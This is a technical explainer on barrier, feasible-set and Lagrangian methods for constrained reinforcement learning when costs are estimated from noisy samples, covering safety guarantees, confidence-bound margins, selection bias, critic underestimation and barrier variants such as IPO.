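# Barrier and feasible-set safety methods when constraints are estimated from noisy samples

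## Optimizing under a constraint that can only be sampled

Barrier and feasible-set methods are algorithms for constrained optimization. They look for the decision with the highest reward among those whose cost stays within a limit, and they aim to keep every decision they try along the way within that limit too. Most of the classical theory assumes that the algorithm can compute the cost of any decision exactly. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, the cost is an expected value over random events, which the algorithm can only estimate by averaging over a limited number of trials. Only some of the classical guarantees still hold with these estimates, and they require more trials.

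### The problem, for a decision and for a policy

Take a machine with adjustable settings x. Its operator wants the most output without exceeding a temperature limit, has only noisy readings, and may break the machine by trying a bad setting. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this as a motivating case. Write R(x) for the expected reward, C(x) for the expected cost and d for the cost limit. The problem is then:

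maximize R(x) subject to C(x) ≤ d.

C(x) is the constraint value at x, and d is its limit. The slack, d − C(x), is positive when C(x) is below the limit and negative when x violates the constraint. The feasible set contains every x with C(x) ≤ d. An algorithm starts at some x₀ and produces the iterates x₁, x₂ and so on.

In reinforcement learning a policy π takes the place of x. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state of the world, a probability for each available action. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a distribution over starting states, a reward r and a cost c for each step, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a cost limit d. The constraint value of a policy is the expected discounted sum

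C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …],

where cₜ is the cost at step t, and R(π) has the same form with rewards. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the example of an industrial robot arm that learns to assemble a new product and could damage itself, the plant or the people nearby. If each step of excessive force costs 1 and every other step costs 0, C(π) is the expected discounted number of such steps. Sometimes the mean cost per step is the more natural quantity, as with the average latency of a cellular network, an example from Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*. In practice the policy is usually a neural network with a long list of parameters. Choosing a policy then means choosing that list, which brings the problem back to the one for x.

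*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applies the same framework to language models, treating the user's prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. Crowdworkers compare pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, because the two can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, complying is more helpful but refusing is safer. The method trains a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a separate cost model to score harmfulness, with positive scores for harmful responses and negative scores for harmless ones.

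Dai and colleagues wanted a cost of at most zero for every response the model could give. They found that hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the expected cost instead, with an adjustable constant to tighten the limit. This is a weaker requirement, because harmless responses score below zero and many of them can offset a few very harmful ones. The expected-cost form has persisted, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still presents their method, Safe RLHF, in those terms, with an added penalty for drifting from a reference model.

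### Three ways to respect a known limit

Suppose for now that C is known exactly. Consider a problem with one variable, x, where the reward and the cost both equal x and the cost limit is 10. The optimum is x = 10, but the main methods reach it in different ways.

**The log barrier** turns the constraint into a penalty. The method maximizes

R(x) + η log(d − C(x)),

where η is the barrier weight. As the slack approaches zero the logarithm falls without bound, so an exact optimizer that starts inside the feasible set and takes small enough steps has no reason to leave it. In the example the derivative is 1 − η/(10 − x), which is zero at x = 10 − η. A weight of 1 gives x = 9 and a weight of 0.1 gives x = 9.9, so the loss of reward is exactly η. For convex problems with m constraints, Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, bound the loss by mη. Their procedure solves the problem with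 a large weight, divides the weight by a factor such as 10 or 20, and starts again from the last solution. It needs a starting point with strictly positive slack, because the logarithm does not exist otherwise.

Liu and colleagues added the same term to a policy-learning objective and stated the same bound. But in their proof, they treat a point where the gradient is zero as a global minimum. This is valid for convex problems but generally not for neural-network policies, so the bound is better read as a guide to choosing η than as a guarantee.

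**Feasible-set updates** keep the constraint separate from the objective. At each iteration, the algorithm considers only policies in a trust region, meaning those close enough to the current policy for local estimates to be usable. Among those it predicts to be within the limit, it picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Starting from x = 7 with a trust region of radius 2, the iterates in the example are 9 and then 10. The method ends exactly on the limit, whereas the barrier stops η short of it. The best-known version for neural networks is Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), by Achiam and colleagues. Its predictions are approximate even when every expectation is exact, so they prove only near-satisfaction, meaning that an update may overshoot the limit by an amount that grows with the size of the trust region.

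**The Lagrangian method** is the usual alternative to both. It maximizes R(x) − λ(C(x) − d) while raising the multiplier λ in proportion to the violation and lowering it, but never below zero, when there is slack. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violation. The method is popular largely because it is simple to add to existing code.

Its weakness shows up even in the toy problem. The slope of the objective is 1 − λ, so x climbs as long as λ is below 1, and λ climbs only once x has passed 10. With very small steps, and a rate α for the multiplier, x obeys

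x″ = −α(x − 10),

which is the equation of a frictionless spring. Started anywhere but at the exact answer, x swings around 10 indefinitely and spends half its time in violation. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, set out the general version: damping comes from the curvature of the reward and the cost, and a linear problem has none. They borrowed a remedy from control engineering, adding terms to the multiplier that respond to the current violation and to its rate of change. On a simulated robot task with a cost limit of 200, the plain method oscillated throughout training and theirs damped the swings. Work on the problem continues; *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces their controller with one that also estimates and cancels disturbances.

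The barrier and Lagrangian methods are closely related. The gradient of the barrier objective is ∇R − (η/slack)∇C, which is the Lagrangian gradient with λ = η/slack. The barrier method therefore sets λ from the remaining slack and raises it before the limit is reached, while the Lagrangian method raises it only after a violation. The drawback of the barrier method is that it divides by the slack. Stooke and colleagues remarked that barrier methods typically assume feasible iterates, and that this may be a problem with a randomly initialized policy or noisy cost estimates.

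### What the algorithm sees instead of the constraint

When C is unknown, the algorithm may be able to use an unbiased noisy estimate instead. To get one, the operator runs the policy n times and averages the costs. The variance of this average is proportional to 1/n. Subtracting the average from d gives the estimated slack.

In the toy problem at x = 9.9 with η = 0.1, the true slack is 0.1, and the barrier gradient has magnitude η/slack = 1. If the slack is estimated at 0.15, the magnitude drops to 0.67 and the algorithm moves towards the limit. If the estimate is 0.05, the magnitude doubles to 2 and the algorithm retreats. These two errors in the slack are equal and opposite, but the resulting magnitudes average 1.33, so an unbiased slack estimate produces a biased barrier gradient. Usmanova and colleagues bound this bias in general, and their bound grows as the slack shrinks. If the estimate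 is −0.05, the logarithm is undefined. This is a spurious violation, in which the estimate puts a feasible iterate over the limit. A missed violation is the opposite error, and how often each occurs depends on the noise, the slack and n.

Constraint estimates can also be biased because the discounted sum in a CMDP is infinite, while each trial has to stop. In *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2025) cut each trajectory after H steps and bound the resulting bias by γᴴ/(1 − γ) when per-step values lie between −1 and 1. With γ = 0.99, stopping after 500 steps can shift the estimate by up to 0.66, and stopping after 1,000 steps by up to 0.004. Whether a bias of 0.66 matters depends on how much slack the constraint has.

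The algorithm also needs a gradient to determine which changes to the policy would lower the cost. Ni and Kamgarpour compute one from the same trajectories, weighting each step's cost by how the parameters affect the probability of the actions that led up to it. If only values are available, the algorithm can estimate the gradient by comparing measurements at nearby points. In the analysis of Usmanova and colleagues, this multiplies the number of measurements by the square of the number of parameters, which is practical for ten parameters but not for a large neural network.

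The cost estimate often comes from a learned critic, a neural network that predicts cost. Some critics learn from data from earlier policies, and *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) lists value-estimation bias as a common defect of methods that reuse data in this way. Safe RLHF also uses a learned cost model. Scoring more samples with a biased critic does not remove the bias. If a cost model fails to detect some kind of harm, averaging its scores over a million responses reduces the sampling noise, but the estimate still omits that harm.

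### Four promises that go by the name of safety

Papers in this field often claim that a method "satisfies the constraint", which can mean at least four things. Someone who chooses a method based on that phrase may well get one that satisfies the constraint in a different sense from the one they need.

The weakest guarantee is **feasibility on average at convergence**, which means that the mean constraint value of the iterates exceeds d by little or nothing. A run that alternates between policies with constraint values of 15 and 35 meets a limit of 25 on average, even though half its policies violate it. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) call this error cancellation in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. They point out that it affected all the regret bounds then known for primal-dual algorithms, the family that includes the Lagrangian method, and prove the first such bound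 without it. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that even then the guarantee covers a mixture, in which the operator draws one of the run's policies at random, and does not directly cover the final policy. Average feasibility is enough when the constrained quantity adds up across the run, as with an energy budget or a network's mean latency. It is also acceptable for training in a simulator if the operator deploys the mixture or has a separate guarantee for the final policy.

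Learning on real equipment calls for **feasibility of every iterate with high probability**. The arm on the factory floor and the machine with the temperature limit are both in use while the algorithm is still learning, and a more cautious policy later cannot undo damage already done. Ni and Kamgarpour prove this guarantee for a log-barrier method that starts from a safe policy. To come within ε of the best reward, the method needs on the order of ε⁻⁶ samples, against ε⁻⁴ for a comparable method that guarantees zero violation only on average. Ten times the accuracy therefore takes about a million times the samples, rather than ten thousand. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the guarantee to the slightly perturbed policies that an algorithm runs to estimate its gradients, which matters because the robot executes those policies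 too.

This property is usually called safe exploration, but the term is ambiguous. Ni and Kamgarpour use it to mean that each policy's expected cost is within the limit. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) uses it to mean that the system never enters a forbidden state, which is far stricter.

A guarantee that **the returned solution is feasible with high probability** does not cover the policies tried during training. It suits a language model that stays in the laboratory until someone decides to release it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build a method with this guarantee. The probability that it returns an unsafe model is at most a limit the user chooses, and it may return "No Solution Found" instead of a model. They observe that Safe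 RLHF has no such guarantee. Their own guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, so errors in the cost model carry over to it.

All of these guarantees concern an expected cost, which can be acceptable even when single episodes go badly. A **chance constraint** instead requires the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold to stay below some small number. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station on the battery it has. A policy whose average consumption just equals the battery's charge could strand the car on half its trips. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) also describes the extreme version, in which the probability of exceeding the limit must be zero.

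In practice, costs in the tail can be far higher than the mean. On a simulated driving task in *Saute RL* (2022), CPO had a mean cost of 16.75 during training, but a tenth of episodes had costs of 53 or more. A Lagrangian variant aimed at the worst episodes reduced the mean to 1.02, yet one episode in a hundred still had a cost of at least 39, which the mean alone would not reveal. When costs cannot be negative, a limit on the mean does restrict the tail a little, since at most a quarter of episodes can have costs of four times the mean or more. That bound is too weak to protect a stranded car or a medical patient.

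A chance constraint changes which quantity is limited, while the other promises differ in which policies the limit covers, so in principle a method could keep every iterate within a chance constraint. Usmanova and colleagues describe the chance-constraint literature as focused on the end of the optimization rather than the learning process, and note that its methods typically need either many unsafe measurements or prior knowledge of the constraint's structure.

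## Estimating the constraint: false alarms, missed violations and sample size

Each of these guarantees depends on judging from a batch of episodes whether a policy is within its limit, and that judgment is often wrong when the batch is small.

Suppose the cost limit is 25, the cost of a single episode has a standard deviation of 20, and the algorithm averages 50 episodes before each update. The standard error of the average is then 20/√50 = 2.83. A policy with a true cost of 23 is feasible, but its batch average exceeds 25 whenever the sampling error is above +2, or 0.71 standard errors. If the errors are roughly normal, this false alarm occurs in 24% of batches. A policy with a true cost of 27 has a batch average below 25 equally often, which is a missed violation.

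The error rate falls quickly with distance from the limit. At a true cost of 20, only 4% of batches give a false alarm, but this rises to 36% at 24 and about half exactly on the limit. The best feasible policy usually lies on or close to the limit, so a successful optimizer ends up where the check is least reliable.

To bring the error rate down to δ for a policy whose true cost is a distance s from the limit, the batch needs

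n = (zσ/s)²

episodes, where σ is the standard deviation and z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. For δ = 1%, z is 2.33, so a distance of 2 takes about 541 episodes. A distance of 1 takes about 2,165, and a distance of 0.1 more than 200,000. The count is of episodes, not steps, because steps within an episode depend on one another.

If the policy stayed at a true cost of 23 for 1,000 updates, the log of the finished run would contain about 240 apparent violations. Averaging ten consecutive batches cuts the standard error to 0.89 and the false alarm rate to about 1%, but the average covers the policies of the last ten updates and may miss a recent change.

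### From a confidence bound to a safety margin

With a batch of 541 episodes, the algorithm detects a violation of the cost limit of 25 at least 99% of the time only if the policy's true cost is 27 or more. A policy with a true cost of 25.1 would pass 45% of the time. To guard against every infeasible policy, the algorithm needs a safety margin m, so that it accepts a policy only if the batch average is at most 25 − m.

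The margin m comes from a one-sided high-confidence bound. Suppose that, for any policy, the batch average plus m is at least the true cost with probability 1 − δ. An infeasible policy has a true cost above 25, but it passes only if its average plus m is at most 25. It can therefore pass only when the bound fails, which happens with probability at most δ.

If the batch average is close to normally distributed, the margin is m = zσ/√n. With 50 episodes and δ = 1%, the margin is 6.6, so the average must be 18.4 or lower to pass. A feasible policy with a true cost of 23 then passes only 5% of the time. Accepting that policy 99% of the time, while rejecting any policy above the limit just as reliably, takes 2,165 episodes.

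The normal formula can fail badly when costs are rare and large. Suppose, in a different task with the same limit, that 1% of episodes end in an accident costing 2,600 and the rest cost nothing. The true average cost is 26, which is over the limit, but 61% of 50-episode batches contain no accident. In those batches the sample average and standard deviation are both zero, so the margin is zero and the policy passes. Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021), in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, cite a common rule that Student's t, the usual version of the normal bound when the standard deviation is unknown, needs more than 30 samples. They give an example with log-normal data in which the distribution of the sample average is still visibly skewed at 80 samples. They also warn that importance-weighted estimates, which reweight data from an old policy to evaluate a new one, can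 stay skewed in much larger samples.

Other bounds hold for any distribution on a known range [a, b]. Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin

m = (b − a)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

It ignores the variance and so allows for the worst distribution on the range. The empirical Bernstein bound, which Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved in its present form, uses the sample standard deviation σ̂:

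m = σ̂√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 7(b − a) ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The range now appears only in a term that shrinks like 1/n, much faster than 1/√n. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the 2 inside the logarithm is there because the variance has to be bounded as well as the mean.

The table applies all three to the running example, assuming that an episode's cost is between 0 and 200 and that the sample standard deviation is 20. The last column is for repeated checks, the problem discussed next.

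| Bound (δ = 1%) | Margin with 50 episodes | Episodes for a margin of 2 | Episodes per update for a margin of 2, over 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6.6 | 541 | 1,819 |
| Hoeffding | 42.9 | 23,026 | 57,565 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 59.7 | 3,028 | 6,975 |

With 50 episodes, the margins of both distribution-free bounds exceed the limit, so they would reject even a policy that never incurred a cost. Empirical Bernstein gives a smaller margin than Hoeffding from about 110 episodes here. *Bounding Means of Discrete Distributions* (2021) found that this happened at about 600 in its own tests; the crossover depends on how the standard deviation compares with the range. If an episode's cost could reach 1,000, a margin of 2 would require about 576,000 episodes under Hoeffding and 9,300 under empirical Bernstein.

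Two other bounds work better for small batches. Anderson's 1969 bound also holds for every distribution on the range, and it is never looser than Hoeffding's at ordinary confidence levels. According to Phan and colleagues, it tends to be significantly tighter than empirical Bernstein unless the variance is tiny compared with the range, and their own bound is at least as tight as Anderson's on every sample.

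Many practitioners will still use the normal bound, because in this example it needs less than a fifth of the data. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) defend such approximations where data are scarce, noting that they are common even in high-risk medical research, and ask researchers to state the assumptions clearly. The normal assumption is probably reasonable for a constraint on average latency, but for a constraint on collisions it is the assumption most likely to be false.

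### Repeating the check at every update

With an error rate of 1% per check, the chance of at least one error over a long run is much higher than 1%. If every policy in a run of 1,000 updates were just above the limit, the checks would miss about ten violations, and the chance of missing none would be about 1 in 23,000.

The standard fix uses the union bound (Boole's inequality), under which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. To keep the total error probability within δ over T updates, the algorithm allows each check an error probability of δ/T. The policy at each update depends on earlier batches, but the error bounds still hold as long as the algorithm evaluates the policy on fresh episodes. If T is not known in advance, the algorithm can allow update t an error probability of 6δ/(π²t²), since these sum to δ over infinitely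 many updates.

In the formulas, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(T/δ), which grows slowly with the number of updates T. The normal bound requires 1,819 episodes per update for 1,000 updates, instead of 541, and about 3,150 for a million updates. Collecting the total is harder, because 1,000 updates require 1.8 million episodes. With 50 episodes per update, the margin for 1,000 updates would be 12.1, almost half the limit.

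The smaller allowance also makes the normal approximation less trustworthy. Each check now has a permitted error rate of 1 in 100,000, and the central limit theorem is unreliable that far into the tail, especially for skewed costs. In a long run, empirical Bernstein is therefore worth the extra samples it needs if the guarantee must be rigorous.

### How selection favours underestimates

So far, each policy was chosen without looking at the batch used to test it. Many algorithms use the same episodes to choose the policy and to estimate its cost, which makes a missed violation much more likely.

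Suppose an optimizer has ten candidates, each with a true cost of 27, and estimates each cost from 50 separate episodes without a margin. Each candidate appears safe 24% of the time, but at least one of the ten does 94% of the time. If the infeasible candidates also earn more reward, as they often do when reward and cost conflict, the optimizer will choose one that appears safe by chance. With 100 such candidates, the lowest estimate would average about 19.9.

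A margin reduces the problem but does not solve it. Thomas and colleagues consider an algorithm that maximizes its objective over all the solutions that the data suggest are safe, at confidence level 1 − δ. They show that the probability of returning an unsafe solution can be as large as

min{1, δ|Θ|},

where |Θ| is the number of candidates. The reasoning is the union bound again: each unsafe candidate has a chance of up to δ of looking safe, and one mistake is enough if the optimizer goes on to pick it. The full δ|Θ| is a worst case, in which the mistakes never coincide. For 100 independent candidates just above the limit, with δ = 1%, the chance that at least one passes is 63% rather than 100%. Their regression experiments show a related failure. Methods that merely penalized discriminatory predictions still returned models that discriminated significantly when data were scarce, even under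 a heavy penalty. A model can score zero on a small sample and do badly on new data.

Replacing δ with δ/|Θ| corrects for searching over a finite list of candidates. Maurer and Pontil state both Hoeffding's inequality and their own bound in this form, with the number of candidates inside the logarithm. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a search over a million candidates needs only four times as much data as a single candidate.

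A neural network's parameters vary continuously, so the policies it can represent do not form a finite list, and one gradient step implicitly compares a neighbourhood of them on the same batch. Maurer and Pontil extend their bound to infinite classes by counting how many of their functions can be distinguished on a sample. However, the constants are larger, and for a network with millions of parameters the count is likely to make the bound useless. The practical alternative is to test the chosen policy on episodes that were not used to choose it.

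### Bias that larger batches do not remove

Unlike the errors above, bias does not shrink as the batch grows. If the estimate is 2 too low on average, a policy with a true cost of 26.9 passes a check that has no margin about half the time on a small batch and almost always on a very large one.

The cost critic is a common source of such bias in reinforcement learning. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) traces the bias to how critics learn. In the simplest version, the critic's target for an action is the immediate cost plus the discounted cost of the next action with the lowest estimated cost. Because the estimates are noisy, the same selection effect occurs during training, and the smallest estimate is on average lower than the smallest true cost. If four actions each have a true cost of 10 and the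 estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, the minimum averages about 7.9.

The error then spreads, because each estimate becomes part of the target for the state before it. If the minimum lowers the estimate by b at every step, the total error is γb/(1 − γ), which is 99b for a discount factor γ of 0.99. A bias of 0.02 per step would therefore reduce the estimate of a true cost of 27 to about 25.

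Most current methods take no explicit minimum, because a separate policy network chooses the actions. Gao and colleagues argue that cost is still underestimated whenever an update pushes the policy towards actions with low predicted cost. Algorithms push hardest after a violation, so the critic is likely to underestimate cost when the policy is already over the limit. To test for underestimation, they compared the critics' predictions with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The critics in both CPO and the PID Lagrangian method, the version with the extra control terms, consistently and significantly underestimated cost in the environments they tested.

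Other groups have found the same bias, particularly in off-policy methods, which reuse data from earlier policies. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Lagrangian methods use the cost estimate to update both the policy and the multiplier, so an error in the estimate distorts both. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, found that critics underestimated cost early in training on robot navigation tasks, while the policies were violating the limit. Their new exploration strategy, designed to control such violations, made little difference on these tasks. They concluded that underestimation, rather than exploration, is the major bottleneck when costs are sparse.

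Bias matters less in a reward critic than in a cost critic. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains that a reward critic only has to rank actions correctly, so an error that shifts every estimate equally is harmless. A constraint compares the cost with a fixed number, so the same shift can make an infeasible policy look feasible. The paper trains several cost critics and uses their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. The added term acts as a safety margin that grows when the critics disagree, and it reduces the set of policies the algorithm will accept. The method assumes that the critics make different errors, but critics trained on the same data may all make the same one.

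**MICE**, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, raises the cost estimate only near states that have already proved dangerous. The name stands for Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation. The algorithm stores the states in which the latest policy incurred a cost, in compressed form. For each new state it finds the ten nearest stored ones and calculates an extra, "intrinsic" cost

√(Σ ξ/(distance² + ξ)), with ξ = 0.001.

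An identical stored state contributes 1 to the sum, and one at a distance of 0.1 contributes only 0.09, so the effect is very local. The critic trains on the real cost plus β times the normalized intrinsic cost. β increases when the critic's predictions are lower than the costs measured on the current policy's trajectories, and decreases when the predictions are too high.

Gao and colleagues added MICE to both CPO and the PID Lagrangian method. They tested it mainly on four navigation tasks and four tasks in which a simulated robot runs under a speed limit. The cost limit was 25, as in the running example, and they ran each method with six random seeds for 10 million steps. On the speed tasks, MICE stayed within the cost limit throughout training. On the navigation tasks, it violated the cost limit much less than the baselines did, with similar or better reward, and the critic's bias moved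 towards zero.

Two further experiments suggest that the benefit does not come from caution alone. Replacing the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 reduced the reward, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3. Training two cost critics and using the higher of their predictions reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, which Gao and colleagues attribute to the remaining correlation between the two networks.

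The theory behind MICE offers less reassurance than the experiments. Gao and colleagues prove that the true cost after an update is at most

d − I + √(2φ)γε/(1 − γ)²,

where I is the expected discounted sum of the weighted intrinsic costs, φ is the size of the trust region, and ε is the largest expected change in cost, over all states, from switching to the new policy's action for one step. I acts as an automatic safety margin. But with their settings, γ = 0.99 and φ = 0.01, the last term is 1,400ε, so an ε of just 0.1 would allow an overshoot of up to 140, less I, on a limit of 25. The proof also treats the current policy's cost and the predicted changes as exact, so it leaves out the sampling error discussed above. A separate proof that the critic converges to the right values covers finite problems with a lookup table, not neural networks.

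The simulator in the experiments reported the cost of each state without noise. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real costs may be noisy, in which case the memory could store the wrong states. They suggest storing states by their expected cumulative cost instead.

An operator can test a critic with the comparison that Gao and colleagues made. With a standard deviation of 20, the average of 1,000 episodes has a standard error of 0.63, so a bias of 2 would be clear, but 50 episodes would be too few to reveal it. A run of 10 million steps contains only about 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, so one test with 1,000 episodes uses a tenth of the run's data. Those 10,000 episodes are also far fewer than the 1.8 million that the union bound required for 1,000 checked updates.

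A critic may also have less to learn from as the policy improves. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, study a stricter problem, in which the system must never enter a forbidden state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a safer policy has a larger upper bound on the relative error of the learned safety estimate, because violations become rarer in the data. A larger bound does not prove a larger error, but relative error also grows when accident frequency is estimated by simple counting. With 50 episodes, the standard error is about 42% of the accident rate if that rate is 10%, and 141% if it is 1%. The absolute error falls from 4.2 to 1.4 percentage points, so a check on the average accident rate becomes more precise even as the critic sees fewer examples of what causes accidents. Yang and colleagues' remedy is to train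 a second policy that violates the constraint on purpose and to let it collect half of the data once violations become rare. That is acceptable in a simulator, but on real equipment it would cause the damage that the constraint is meant to prevent.

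## Choosing a barrier objective when the estimated slack can be zero or negative

A log barrier is defined only for positive slack, but near the limit, the slack estimated from a small batch is often zero or negative. Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO), which Liu and colleagues published in 2019, has no formula for that case. Later barrier methods do, but each makes the penalty finite at the limit, so a policy can cross the limit.

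### IPO and its optimality bound

IPO builds on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy on any one batch of data. PPO maximizes

L(θ) = E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)],

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and ρ is the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's. A is the advantage, meaning how much more reward the action earns than the old policy's average from the same state. If A is positive, raising ρ above 1 + ε adds nothing to the objective. IPO adds a log barrier for each of m constraints and maximizes

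L(θ) + (1/t) Σ log(dᵢ − Cᵢ),

so t is the reciprocal of the barrier weight η. At each iteration, the algorithm runs the current policy, calculates advantages and average costs, and takes a gradient step on this sum.

The bound of m/t on the loss follows from the Lagrangian. Let sᵢ be the slack of constraint i at the optimum θ*. The gradient of the barrier objective is zero at θ*, so ∇L = Σ λᵢ∇Cᵢ with λᵢ = 1/(tsᵢ). This is also the first-order condition for a maximum of the Lagrangian L + Σ λᵢ(dᵢ − Cᵢ), whose value at θ* is L(θ*) + m/t because each λᵢsᵢ equals 1/t. For any feasible policy the Lagrangian is at least L, so if θ* maximizes the Lagrangian, no feasible policy can have an L above L(θ*) + m/t.

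The slack cancels only if it has the same value in both places. If the true slack is 2 but the algorithm divides by an estimate of 0.2, the product is 10/t instead of 1/t. The argument also applies only at the exact optimum and assumes that the slack there is positive. It does not show that the policies IPO tries along the way are feasible. It also bounds the loss only in L, which approximates the true reward only for policies close to the previous one.

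Liu and colleagues tested IPO on three simulated-robot tasks and a grid world, with ten random seeds each. In one task, a robot collects apples among bombs, with a limit of 0.1 bombs per episode. IPO earned more reward than CPO and collected fewer bombs, although CPO converged faster. When the limit was raised to one bomb, CPO's policies collected about one on average and IPO's about 0.25, with nearly the same reward as algorithms with no constraint.

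The untrained policy collected about 0.8 bombs, so its slack under the original limit was about −0.7. IPO's objective is undefined at negative slack, and the published procedure has no step for this case. In *P2BPO*, a 2024 paper on an alternative barrier, Dey, Dasgupta and Dey call IPO's assumption of a feasible starting policy unrealistic. Liu and colleagues tested IPO with random noise in the robot's actions, and it still found a satisfactory policy at the middle of three noise levels. But they did not vary the number of trajectories per update, so the experiment gives little evidence about small batches.

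### Dividing one noisy estimate by another

With sampled data, the gradient of the barrier term is −(η/ŝ)ĝ, where ŝ is the estimated slack and ĝ is the estimated gradient of the cost. In the running example, with a limit of 25, a true slack of 2 and a standard error of 2.83, the correct weight on the cost gradient is η/2.

If a batch averages 24.8, the estimated slack is 0.2 and the weight is ten times too large. About 2% of batches give a positive weight at least that large. In another 24%, the false alarms, the logarithm is undefined. The estimated slack can also be exactly zero. If every episode's cost is a whole number, the average of 50 episodes is a multiple of 0.02, and it equals the limit in about one batch in 450.

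Code that calculates only the gradient may give no error message when the estimated slack is negative. It divides by the slack and gets a negative weight, and the update then pushes the cost up. An operator should therefore check for negative estimates explicitly.

The extreme weights do not average out, because the chance that the weight exceeds k times its correct value falls only in proportion to 1/k. If the errors are normal, the weight has no finite mean, even among batches with positive estimated slack. The slack estimate ŝ and the cost gradient estimate ĝ also usually come from the same episodes, so a few episodes with unusually high cost can shrink ŝ and dominate ĝ at the same time.

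Larger batches help, but they have to grow quickly as the policy approaches the limit. A small error e in the slack changes the weight by about ηe/s², where s is the true slack. Keeping that change below a fixed size takes a number of episodes proportional to 1/s⁴, so halving the slack requires 16 times as many episodes. *Safe non-smooth black-box optimization with application to policy search* (2019) also points out that the barrier's gradient grows to infinity at the boundary, so any bound on how fast the gradient changes can only be local. A step that is safe at a slack of 10 may overshoot at a slack of 1, so log-barrier methods with feasibility proofs tie the step size to the slack.

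A larger t reduces the loss of reward but, as *CSPO* (2026) notes, makes the gradients near the boundary steeper. It also moves the solution closer to the boundary, where the estimates are least reliable. In the toy problem where reward and cost both equal x, now with a limit of 25 and the noise of the running example, the exact barrier stops at a slack of η. To keep undefined batches down to 1%, η must be 6.6, which reduces the reward by 6.6. This equals the safety margin that the normal bound gave for 50 episodes.

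### Capping the weight

The simplest repair is to cap the weight. OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, does this in its version of IPO. It divides a constant κ by the limit minus the average episode cost, and substitutes a preset maximum if the result is negative or too large. It then combines the reward advantage Aᵣ and the cost advantage A꜀ as

(Aᵣ − wA꜀)/(1 + w),

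where w is the capped weight. Dividing by 1 + w stops a large weight from inflating the update, although it still changes the update's direction.

If the weight is capped, the algorithm can always calculate an update, but a policy 100 over the limit gets the same weight as one 0.1 over. The policy returns below the limit only if the cap exceeds the weight needed to balance the reward gradient. In the toy problem, the reward and constraint gradients are equal in size, so the required weight is 1. If the cap is below 1, the reward gradient is always larger than the weighted constraint gradient, so x rises past the limit and keeps rising.

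A high cap has a different drawback, which is that the policy gives up more reward to keep extra slack. With η = 2 and exact slack, the toy policy settles at a slack of 2. With noisy estimates and a cap of 10, the average weight at a slack of 2 is about 3.5 instead of 1, mostly because of the false alarms, and the policy settles at a slack of about 5. With a cap of 2, it settles just under 3. The cap therefore affects reward even if the operator thinks of it as a numerical safeguard.

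Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Deep Networks*, extend the logarithm with a straight line instead. As a penalty to minimize, their function is

−(1/t) log s, if s ≥ 1/t²;
−ts + (2/t) log t + 1/t, otherwise.

The two pieces have the same value and slope where they meet. The weight on the cost gradient is 1/(ts) on the first piece and t on the second, so the penalty has the same gradient as a clipped barrier with a cap of t. Unlike clipping the gradient alone, it also gives the penalty a value everywhere, which an operator can plot or use to compare two policies. Kervadec and colleagues show that the usual gap bound of 1/t per constraint still holds if the solution is feasible and a global optimum, but they do not show that it will be feasible.

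The extension was designed for image-segmentation networks, because finding a feasible starting network is itself hard. The constraints limited quantities such as the size of the region the network marks, which a program can calculate exactly from the network's output. On synthetic images with limits on both the size and the position of the target, the extension scored 0.945 out of 1 for overlap with the correct region, compared with 0.798 for a modified Lagrangian method and 0.005 for the standard one.

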